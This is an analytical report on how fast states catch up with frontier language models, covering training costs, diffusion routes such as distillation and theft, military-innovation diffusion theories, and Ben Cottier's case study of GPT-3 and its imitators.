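# How quickly states acquire the capabilities of frontier language models

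## What it means for a state to catch up with a frontier model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce text of its own. This training also lets it write software, translate, summarize documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable language models in the world at a given date. Private companies, most of them American, build these models. Since 2023, every model to hold the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark results, has come from the United States. Governments want these capabilities too. For example, ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a summary of a US congressional investigation, reports that the Chinese military has looked into using the models for purposes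 ranging from cyber attack drills to medical records.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who first had it to others. The lag is the number of months between the first model reaching a level of capability and a later actor reaching it. A country's lag depends on what counts as reaching that level. A ministry that rents a frontier model, an army that runs a downloaded one on its own servers, and a country whose laboratories can train a model of equal capability have all caught up in some sense, possibly years apart.

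### How a model is made and run

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes how developers make a model in stages. They first collect and clean text, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they feed the text to a network of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths, and over billions or trillions of examples the network learns a great deal about language and the world. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion of them. In post-training, developers make the raw model useful by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding good answers. This stage needs less computing and a lot of human labor.

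Pre-training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The usual measure of its size is training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, about 2 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023, and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 of 2025, though it labels the last figure speculative. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Most of a laboratory's computing goes into experiments to find out which designs work, as Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so a follower that already knows which designs work needs much less computing.

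Skilled staff can partly substitute for computing power. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, estimated that a group with about $10 million for computing could reproduce GPT-3 with about four experienced people, while a group with $2 million would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had.

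Running a finished model, called inference, requires its weights and enough chips to hold them in memory. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 fills 350 gigabytes, or five chips of 80 gigabytes each. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026), and would fill seventy such chips at the same precision. Operators can use fewer chips by storing the numbers less precisely, with some loss of quality. Running a model still costs much less than training it. Cottier estimated that using BLOOM, a downloadable model similar to GPT-3, around the clock for a day would cost $240 in computing and generate about 150 million words. Newer reasoning models need more computing per question because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a state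 that wants thousands of officials to use one at once needs a data center.

### Four things a state can have

The least demanding form of catching up is hosted access, which means using a model through an account while it runs on its owner's computers. It takes a contract and a network connection. The owner decides what the model will refuse to do and can close the account, and the owner's government may also restrict access. AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on three unnamed sources, reports that in mid-2026 Chinese authorities met the country's top technology firms about restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

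A state may instead hold the weights of someone else's model. Many developers, including most of the leading Chinese ones, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once such a model is released, nobody can recall it, its developer cannot see how it is used, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. These models also appeal to armed forces because they can run on machines with no outside connection. The Chinese military has explored using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax on isolated internal networks, ChinaTechNews reports. A state can adapt a model it holds, but it depends on the same developer for next year's model.

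A state that can train a comparable model itself no longer has that dependence, but comparability is a demanding standard. In the spring of 2023, the United Arab Emirates could train a language model but not a frontier one. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in Abu Dhabi, published Falcon-40B that spring. The model scores about 102 on Epoch AI's index, against 126 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, a gap well outside the error margins. GPT-4 used nearly ninety times as much training compute.

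Fielding a system means putting it into regular use in an armed force or agency, not just buying or testing it. The congressional investigators found procurement records in which the Chinese military sought servers able to run DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models for a command system. Such a tender is evidence of intent and a budget, but it doesn't show whether any staff officer uses the system. Whether a state rents a model, downloads one or builds its own, it has to connect the model to its own data and train people to work with it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz calls the money and organizational flexibility a state can bring to this its adoption capacity, which varies a good deal between states.

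Events in 2026 show how far apart the four dates can be. In the spring, the American company Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model's skill at attacking software too dangerous. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) with comparable ability to build complete cyber exploits was free to download. The committee wants restrictions on Chinese models, and its comparison comes from an American developer that it does not name. Epoch AI's own tests found a somewhat longer gap. Its *Open-weight models* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matches the cyber skills of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

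How long a government with no AI industry takes to catch up with Mythos Preview depends on what catching up means. Hosted access required Anthropic's consent, so the wait might have been nothing or might never end. After five to seven months, the government could download the weights of a nearly equal model, paying only for the download and some servers. It still cannot train such a model itself. Nor could its cyber command put the model to use on the day of the download, because nobody there had been trained to use it.

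### Companies and their governments

A state actor here is a government, its armed forces, its agencies or a group working on their orders, which excludes private companies. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, rivaled the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. This means that Moonshot had drawn closer to the frontier, which is different from the Chinese state doing so. Moonshot's engineers, training code and plans for its next model remain its own until the state gets hold of them.

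This can fail even for the leading country, as the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense showed. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*, and it declared the company a supply-chain risk when the dispute came to a head. A federal judge struck the measure down on August 27, 2026, according to Weinger's *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Four weeks later an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes as a victory for the Pentagon. But the ruling meant that the American armed forces, by their own choice, could not contract for one of the world's strongest models, while private customers could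 still use it.

States still draw on their companies' models. This is simplest when a company publishes its weights, because the government can use them without permission. Other governments can too, so this is a poor way to get ahead of rivals. States usually get access through a contract. Ownership and subsidy give a state more influence over a company. The House Homeland Security Committee lists state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing among the sources of support for leading Chinese developers. This support doesn't prove that an agency can take a model at will, but it makes it harder for a developer to refuse. The talks about overseas access suggest that Beijing also expects a say in what the firms release, and to whom.

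People with links to a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit have also visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. What they discussed is unknown, so the visits are weak evidence of anything beyond interest. A reasonable working rule is to treat a company's release as the earliest date its government could have a home-built model of that level, and to look for separate evidence of when the government had one.

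### The routes by which capability spreads

Cottier classified the ways one actor acquires what another already has, and closely defined four of them: open publication, replication, incremental research and multiple discovery, which this report calls independent discovery. He also named leaks, espionage and extortion, but set them aside because they did not seem to have mattered for the models he studied. Distillation has since become important enough to need its own category.

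| Route | What happens | What the follower ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The developer releases a model, its code, its data or a description of the method | Whatever the developer released; if that includes the weights, the model itself |
| Replication | The follower trains a new model to the same design and matches the original's performance | Its own weights, and the skill to train more |
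| Incremental research | The follower makes a small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better result | Its own weights and a method slightly different from the leader's |
| Independent discovery | Two groups arrive at the same idea or result separately | The same idea, without having copied it |
| Distillation | The follower trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one | Part of the stronger model's ability, in a model the follower owns |
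| Theft | A spy, an insider or an extortionist takes weights, code or secrets | Anything from one trade secret to a complete working model |
| Hosted access | The follower uses the model through an account | Use of the model while the account lasts |

Cottier's strict definition of replication requires an identical architecture, training from scratch and a score within 2 percent of the original's on the same benchmarks. Few followers try to meet it. Researchers usually read what the leader has published, learn some unpublished details by word of mouth, hire people who worked there, and build something similar. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. Knowing that something is possible also helps a laboratory decide which experiments to run.

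Distillation depends on other routes, because the follower must first be able to query the stronger model, either through an account or by running its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples, but that distillation cannot by itself advance the state of the art because it needs a stronger model to start from. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found military researchers training domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Those researchers were using frontier models but had not built one of equal capability.

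The line between distillation and theft is disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee says Chinese developers stole intelligence by using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. The accounts may well have been fraudulent, but the developers obtained only a large collection of answers, and they still had to train a model on them with their own chips and staff. Someone who stole the weights would have the whole model immediately. Measurements of lag should therefore treat the two separately and count harvested outputs as distillation, regardless of whether the accounts were legal.

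### How to read a lag in months

Measuring a lag in months requires two dated series of scores on the same scale, such as the best American and best Chinese results on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far, finds the last date when the best American score was the same or lower, and counts the time between the two dates. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. If the best Chinese score in December is 140, and the best American score was last 140 in May, the lag is seven months.

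The method dates models by their release, but companies use some models internally that they never release, so the actual gap between two laboratories may be longer or shorter than the published one. The method also compares companies rather than states. No index exists of when armed forces field models, so those dates have to come from contracts, tenders and official announcements, and armed forces choose which of these to make public.

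## Theories of how military technology spreads between states

Some armed forces adopt a new way of fighting within a few years, while others need decades or never manage it. Political scientists were studying the reasons long before language models existed. Their cases, such as the spread of battleships and nuclear weapons, show which obstacles have slowed states down.

The best-known account is adoption-capacity theory, which Michael Horowitz set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and armed forces that can change their recruiting, training and operations to suit it.

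### Money and organization

Horowitz's theory covers major military innovations, which are large changes in how leading armed forces fight. A new machine counts only once somebody has worked out how to fight with it. Horowitz dates the start of an innovation's spread to the demonstration point, when the first user's actions make its potential reasonably clear to everyone else. For nuclear weapons, that was the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Other states then have to respond. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz says they can try to adopt the innovation, look for a way to counter it, ally with or against the state that has it, or stay neutral.

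Financial intensity is mainly the cost of each unit, but it also depends on whether civilian firms buy the same technology. Firms that buy it share the cost of developing it, whereas a government must pay for a purely military technology alone. Horowitz predicts that innovations with higher financial intensity spread more slowly and that fewer states try to adopt them.

Horowitz predicts the same for organizational capital, which he describes as "a virtual stockpile of change assets". It is harder to measure than money, so he uses three indicators. The first is how narrowly a force defines its job. The US Marines define theirs more broadly than the US Army, which should make them readier to change. The second is the share of the budget spent on experiments. The third is organizational age. For a state's armed forces, he counts this from the last change of regime or the last major war the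 state lost. Older organizations have more people whose status rests on existing methods and who can block new ones. He judges how much organizational capital an innovation requires by how much its first user had.

Combining the two requirements gives four predictions, which Erik Lin-Greenberg, in *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a set of MIT lecture slides, lays out as a grid:

| Money needed | Organizational change needed | Speed of spread | Effect on the balance of power | Example |
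|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Fast | Small and brief | Chemical weapons |
| High | Low | Medium | Favors states that are already powerful | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Medium | Threatens the established powers | Suicide bombing, blitzkrieg |
| High | High | Slow | Large, with a long advantage for the first user | Aircraft carrier warfare |

Expensive innovations favor rich states. Innovations that require organizational change can work against them, because the richest and most successful forces are the most committed to the old methods. Late adopters also spend less, since they can copy what the first user had to learn by trial and error.

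### Four innovations and their adopters

Horowitz tested the theory on four innovations, chosen to vary in how much money and reorganization they required. The battleship falls in the middle on both. Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, the first battleship whose main armament was all big guns. Germany had its first comparable ships in 1909, and by early 1915 eleven navies had at least one. Brazil was among them because it could order its ships from British yards. *Dreadnought* made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own large fleet. Horowitz argues that this helped Germany, after an initial period of inferiority, because it had no large, outdated fleet to convert or abandon. Navies that could not afford battleships could still threaten them with torpedo boats and submarines.

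Aircraft carriers were much harder to adopt. The Royal Navy introduced the carrier in 1918, but because it was the world's best at fighting with battleships, it used the aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. These three navies were the only ones to fight major carrier campaigns in the Second World War. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. By 2018, China had worked on it for two decades and was only starting to become competent. Flying aircraft from a ship while coordinating it with the rest of a fleet is very difficult, and a navy that owns a carrier still has to learn how to do it. Most countries have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to a review of the book *The Diffusion of Military Power* in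 *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

How many states adopted carrier warfare depends on how strictly adoption is defined. The Yale reviewer objects that Horowitz defines it so strictly that only the United States qualifies, even though France and Britain also have working carriers. The reviewer would prefer a sliding scale, on which France would be close to full adoption. The same problem arises with language models, because an army that uses one in a single office has adopted it in some sense, but not in a way that matters for a war.

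Nuclear weapons required a lot of money but little reorganization, since even a crude bomb gives its owner enormous power. The Soviet Union followed the United States after four years, Britain after seven, France after fifteen and China after nineteen. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its own. Many others could have built them but chose the protection of an alliance with the United States. Horowitz expects the cost to fall as information spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience, and a state can also pay over many years.

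The Yale reviewer argues that a state's wish for a weapon may matter more than its means, citing North Korea, which built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies. South Korea gave up its nuclear program after the United States extended its protection. Horowitz acknowledges that threats affect which states try to adopt an innovation, but claims that they don't explain which states succeed.

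Suicide bombing required little money but a lot of organizational change. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), dates it from the campaign of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, which began in November 1982 and became notorious with the bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983. A bomb cost about $150 by the usual estimate, but a group had to find people willing to kill themselves, train them differently, and accept the loss of members and their knowledge.

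Horowitz started with a database of 823 terrorist groups and kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Of those, 41 had adopted suicide terrorism. Religiously motivated groups had a 50 to 60 percent probability of adopting it when they were at most five years old, 27 percent at fifteen years and 15 percent at twenty-two. For other groups the probability never exceeded 7.5 percent in the first five years, and age made no statistically significant difference. Leading older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted the tactic. FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008) reports that the Palestinian group Fatah adopted it almost two decades after its introduction. Contacts between groups also mattered. Al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but still sent people to learn from Hezbollah before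 bombing two American embassies in 1998.

### Whether non-adopters were unable or unwilling

The suicide bombing case is important evidence for the theory because it is the only one of the four with enough potential adopters for statistical analysis. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reanalyzed it in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it does not support the theory. Horowitz replied, and they answered in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

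One of Gilli and Gilli's objections is to how Horowitz measured a group's age. He subtracted the year it formed from 2006, whether or not it still existed, so a group that formed in 1983 and dissolved a year later counts as 23 years old. His measure therefore shows how recently a group formed, and 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. These groups may have adopted the tactic because they were young and flexible, or people who already wanted to use it may have formed them. Horowitz's data fit both explanations. Gilli and Gilli also used a group's size as the measure of its inflexibility. They took the theory to imply that larger groups would be less likely to adopt the tactic, but found that size either had no effect or made adoption more likely. Horowitz replied that size was never the right measure.

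They also objected that Horowitz assumed every group had an interest in using suicide attacks, so he treated every group that did not use them as unable to. To measure incentive, they added the number of armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the army each group was fighting. Groups facing more mechanized armies were more likely to adopt the tactic, and the effect of a group's age lost statistical significance in seven of their nine models. Horowitz replied that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations, which have little to do with tanks, and that the vehicle data ended in 2001, before the tactic's most prominent decade.

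Gilli and Gilli make the stronger argument about age, though their own measure of incentive is rough. They agree that organization matters, and have argued elsewhere that it slows the spread of drone warfare. Their criticism matters most for explaining why a state has not adopted a technology. An army that has not fielded a language model may be unable to reorganize, or it may have looked at the model and decided it wasn't worth the trouble, and a record of who fielded what and when does not show which reason applies.

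### Why stolen plans may not be enough

Horowitz's theory largely leaves out how hard a technology is to copy, apart from its price. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019), Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become so much more complex that copying them is harder now than it was a century ago. Many scholars had assumed that a rising power can catch up cheaply by copying the leader, and that globalization and hacking have made this easier.

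"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares the British battleship *Dreadnought* with the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Britain tried to keep the design of *Dreadnought* secret, but Germany needed only about three years to build an equivalent, because its steelworks, shipyards and gun makers already had most of the necessary skills. China had far more information about American stealth aircraft, much of it from hacking. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service twelve years after the F-22, and early versions flew with Russian engines. Much of the knowledge needed to build such an aircraft is tacit, meaning that engineers acquire it through years of testing and failure and cannot fully write it down. Thousands of parts also have to work together, and a copied drawing does not show why an earlier version failed.

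In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz calls stealth an outlier that has proved harder to copy than other military technologies of the past few hundred years. If so, the F-22 stealth fighter is a worst case for how long copying takes, and a typical weapon should spread faster.

### Electricity and the skills to use it

Electricity is a general-purpose technology, unlike battleships and stealth fighters, which each do a fairly narrow job. It keeps improving, nearly every part of an economy can use it, and its full benefits come only when people adapt other things to it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the country that spreads such a technology furthest through its economy gains more than the country that invents it. Spreading it requires many ordinary engineers.

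Ding and Allan Dafoe, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, applied this to armed forces in *Engines of power* (2023), a study of military electrification. Electricity changed war mainly through factories that could mass-produce weapons, but also through searchlights, radio and the electric firing of guns, rather than through the death rays people at the time expected. These changes took a long time. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the Royal Navy had wireless telegraphs in 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard their ships.

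The countries that benefited most from military uses of electricity had strong civilian electrical industries. Shortly before the First World War, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while civilian employers paid about $100 for the same skills, so armies struggled to keep electricians and relied on volunteers from industry. Britain had many to draw on, but Russia did not. The Russian military paid for research, trained scientists and subsidized domestic firms, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported essential parts, which it could not replace when the war cut off supplies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders, and they captured 100,000 Russian soldiers.

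Ding and Dafoe used submarines to check whether Russia was simply poor or badly organized. The first modern submarine appeared in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial fleets. Russia had eighteen submarines, some as good as any abroad, and in 1912 it launched the first one that could lay mines. The check is useful but imperfect because the Russian submarines depended on German engines. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge that their broader finding is based on a single technology.

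Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz about who benefits from a technology that civilian companies develop. Horowitz argues in a 2018 article that such technology tends to spread quickly and could narrow the military gap between the United States, China and others. Ding and Dafoe answer that buying one dynamo did not electrify an army. They expect a general-purpose technology to strengthen the leading armed forces if their country also has the strongest civilian industry. The dispute is partly about terms, because Horowitz means access to the technology and Ding and Dafoe mean its use throughout a force. But they also disagree about who is most at risk. Horowitz worries about the leading power, which may cling to its old methods as the Royal Navy did, while Ding and Dafoe worry more about countries with too few engineers.

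### What the theories imply for language models

Horowitz's 2018 article covers narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task, and was written before language models became important. He calls AI an enabler, more like electricity than a missile, and applies his theory in two scenarios.

If armed forces use much the same AI as civilians do, companies pay for the research and spread the results, and firms in other countries copy them for profit. Countries with advanced information economies can then follow quickly, and being first brings little lasting advantage. Some military uses, such as a system that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, may have no civilian equivalent. If those uses are the most important, other countries would have to steal the technology or repeat secret research, and the first user's lead would last longer.

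Language models mostly fit the first scenario, because the same model can summarize a contract or an intelligence report. Financial intensity is low for a defense ministry that rents or downloads a model, but the cost of computing power is the obstacle for a state that wants to train its own. Horowitz argued that if computing stayed too expensive for companies in most countries, AI would spread only through trade, agreements between governments, or espionage. Running a model takes much less computing than training one, so adoption can cost as little as chemical weapons for a state that downloads a model, or as much as a nuclear program for a state that trains a rival. Even so, hundreds of millions of dollars is a small sum beside the price of an aircraft carrier, and a rich government usually has more trouble finding enough chips and experienced staff than finding the money. In *AI and the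 Diffusion of Global Power* (2020), Horowitz expected the cost of computing to fall and universities to train more AI researchers, both of which would help followers.

The main obstacle to fielding a new military technology is reorganization, and how much is needed depends on the use. Horowitz's example of an easy case is Project Maven, an American program to analyze drone footage automatically, which did not threaten any high-status job. His hard case is the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself. The US Navy funded a drone that refuels crewed aircraft instead of an armed successor to the X-47B. By the same logic, a language model that drafts reports should spread through an army quickly, while one that takes over the work of a general's planning staff would require new specialties and changes to promotions, and many officers would have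 reason to resist it.

Gilli and Gilli's complexity argument applies much better to the work behind a model's weights than to the weights themselves. A state that steals a fighter's blueprint still has much to do before it can build the fighter, whereas copied weights work immediately for anyone with enough chips. But advanced chips come from long chains of specialized suppliers, and training a frontier model takes a lot of unpublished know-how, so a state that starts from nothing should need many years to make either. Copied weights, like a copied blueprint, also leave out the failed experiments that would help a state build the next version.

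Ding and Dafoe would focus less on which country trains the best model. They expect armed forces to benefit more from a wide base of AI engineers, who can adapt general models to particular jobs, than from star researchers. They suggest that if AI follows the timeline of electricity, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effect could take until around the 2050s. Language models will probably take less time. Electrification required installing generators, wires and motors, whereas an office can use a language model on the computers it already has. Models can also do some of the programming needed to adopt them. Ding and Dafoe cite evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have produced benefits sooner than older ones. Training staff, securing networks and rewriting procedures would still take years.

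Evidence of how armed forces adopt language models could help decide between these views. If Horowitz is right about old organizations, some small or young armed forces should overtake richer ones in the disruptive uses, even with models they did not build. If Ding and Dafoe are right, the countries with the most AI engineers should pull ahead in many ordinary uses. None of these authors forecasts a lag for language models, so the lags below are inferred from their arguments and from historical cases.

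| Theory | Key barrier | Expected lag for training a comparable model | Expected lag for fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption capacity, where civilian AI is enough (Horowitz) | Computing cost for training, reorganization for fielding | Months to a few years where companies can pay for the computing; most other states may never train one | Months for tools that fit existing jobs; a decade or more for those that change ranks and careers |
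| Adoption capacity, where military AI has no civilian equivalent (Horowitz) | Secret research that rivals must steal or repeat | Years | Years, and longest in forces that are proud of their old methods |
| Complexity of modern weapons (Gilli and Gilli) | Tacit knowledge and specialized industry | A decade or more for a state that must also make its own chips | Short for a model whose weights the state can copy; long for a complex weapon built around one |
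| General-purpose technology (Ding and Dafoe) | Too few ordinary engineers and a weak civilian industry | Possibly short, but of little military importance | Decades for use throughout a force, perhaps until the 2050s |

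## GPT-3 and its first imitators, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. The model could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training, and larger versions did better on many tasks. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but it was the first frontier model whose spread anyone measured closely, which Ben Cottier did in a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities.

Cottier wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. He spent about 500 hours on the project and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Seven of the nine models met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute, about a third of what GPT-3 used. He used compute as a stand-in for ability because Korean and Chinese models can't be scored on the same tests as English ones.

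### The first better model and the first copy

DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, was the first to make a better model than GPT-3. It finished training Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. But DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so a foreign government that relied on public information would have learned of it nineteen months after GPT-3's publication. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, about fourteen months before DeepMind finished training Gopher.

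DeepMind's researchers were already scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, told Cottier that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Google's own researchers had the computing power but less interest, and took about eighteen months to surpass GPT-3 with their model PaLM.

Deliberately copying GPT-3 took longer. Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta kept GPT-3's size and most of its settings and trained the model on 992 Nvidia A100 chips. Over two months, faulty hardware forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Sometimes the model's error suddenly rose, and they had to return to a saved copy and continue with smaller adjustments to the weights. When given no examples in its prompt, the finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard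 language tests and did worse on three.

Cottier counted OPT-175B as a replication of GPT-3 because its average accuracy was only about 2 percent lower, right at his limit. Other researchers objected that the model was much worse in practice, and Cottier conceded that he would probably not count it if he were starting again. On that stricter view, it took 23 months to make a rough copy. Outsiders first got the weights of clearly comparable models in July and August 2022, about 26 months after GPT-3.

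### Why the copy cost less

These are Cottier's estimates of what each project needed, with the ranges in which he is 90 percent confident:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million (5 to 33 million) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15 to 130 million) | $6 million (4 to 10 million) |
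| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start of project to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Better chips, used more efficiently, explain most of the sevenfold difference in cost. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, which can do at most 125 trillion operations a second, while Meta used the A100, which can do 312 trillion and costs about the same to rent. Cottier adds that Meta seems to have reached 47 percent of its chips' theoretical speed, against 21 percent for OpenAI, though he cautions that laboratories may not all measure this percentage in the same way. Together, the two improvements make each operation about 5.6 times cheaper.

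In March 2022, too late to help Meta, DeepMind researchers published a formula that made copying cheaper still. It predicts a model's error L from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, so the second term is 0.06, the third is 0.25, and the predicted error is 2.00. The third term is much larger, which means OpenAI trained a very large model on too little text. A model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens reaches the same predicted error with about 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute. Cottier estimated that the final training run for this smaller model would cost about $0.3 million on a developer's own hardware, or $1 million on rented machines. The formula predicts error in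 guessing text, so two models with the same error may still differ on particular tasks.

### What slowed followers down and what helped them

Computing power was the biggest obstacle to copying GPT-3. Cottier estimated that a typical project spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries (range 3 to 81), and that computing cost GPT-3's developers about 31 times as much as collecting the text. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to copy GPT-3 with free chips from CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted its hardware tested, but there were not enough of them. In February 2022 EleutherAI published a model with 20 billion parameters, trained with less than a third of GPT-3's compute. The model's main developer thought there was a 40 to 50 percent chance that the group had the skill to copy GPT-3 and lacked only the chips. Cottier considered this overconfident because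 the group never faced the problems of a full-size training run.

Expertise was the next obstacle, and a bigger one than the small share of costs that went to salaries suggests, because few people had the necessary experience. To train a model of this size, engineers have to divide it among hundreds of chips and keep them all working together. About 40 percent of the people on successful teams worked on this kind of infrastructure. Every GPT-3-like model had a team of at least ten people, except perhaps the French-funded BLOOM. Meta published the logbook of its training run, including the failures, which gave later developers free access to the kind of practical knowledge that Gilli and Gilli say a copied blueprint leaves out.

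Publicity was the biggest help to followers. OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper with little publicity, and for six weeks Google searches for the model stayed at 1 to 2 percent of their later peak. Then, in July 2020, early users began to show on Twitter that it could write working software. As a share of all Google searches, searches for GPT-3 were most common in China, followed by South Korea, with the United States in seventeenth place. Few people in mainland China can use Google, so the Chinese figure is weak evidence, but Chinese and South Korean companies soon announced models of GPT-3's size. Cottier guesses that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by about six months, with a range of one to eighteen.

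Donated computing and free software also helped. Nvidia's Megatron-LM, a program for dividing a model among many chips, was part of the code for OPT-175B, BLOOM and the Israeli model Jurassic-1-Jumbo. Cottier estimates that the lack of ready-made open code delayed EleutherAI by two months but Meta by only two weeks. Free tools therefore seem to matter most to weaker followers, which would have included most governments.

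### What governments contributed

The table lists the main models from outside the large American and British laboratories. The last column gives Cottier's judgment, which is rough for models that work mainly in other languages.

| Model | Developers | Published | Parameters | Source of computing | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Peng Cheng Laboratory, Huawei and Peking University (China) | April 2021 | 207 billion | Peng Cheng Laboratory | Worse |
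| HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | 204 billion | Naver | Possibly as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | August 2021 | 178 billion | AI21 Labs | Similar |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | October 2021 | 245 billion | Inspur | Probably as good |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | December 2021 | 260 billion | Baidu, with support from Peng Cheng Laboratory | Probably as good |
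| mGPT | Sber (Russia) | 2022 | 13 billion | Sber | Much worse |
| BLOOM | BigScience (international, based in France) | July 2022 | 176 billion | French state | Similar |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu (China) | August 2022 | 130 billion | Zhipu | Probably better |

Naver, an internet company, introduced a new supercomputer in October 2020 and announced HyperClova seven months later. Estimates of the model's training compute differ by a factor of ten, so Cottier gave it only a 50 percent chance of matching GPT-3. AI21 Labs, a start-up that had raised about $34.5 million, probably spent several million of that on its model. Sber, a bank majority-owned by the Russian state, reproduced GPT-3's design on a much smaller scale. In its developers' own comparison, the model performed about as well as a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters.

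The Chinese state came closest to building a model itself. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) built PanGu-α as a Chinese counterpart to GPT-3, which was trained mostly on English and available only through OpenAI's restricted service. They filtered about 80 terabytes of raw data down to 1.1 terabytes of Chinese text and trained on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 processors. PanGu-α has more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, which took 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Cottier thinks the developers may have run out of time or money, or met a technical fault they could not fix. They tested learning from a few examples only on versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, not on the full model.

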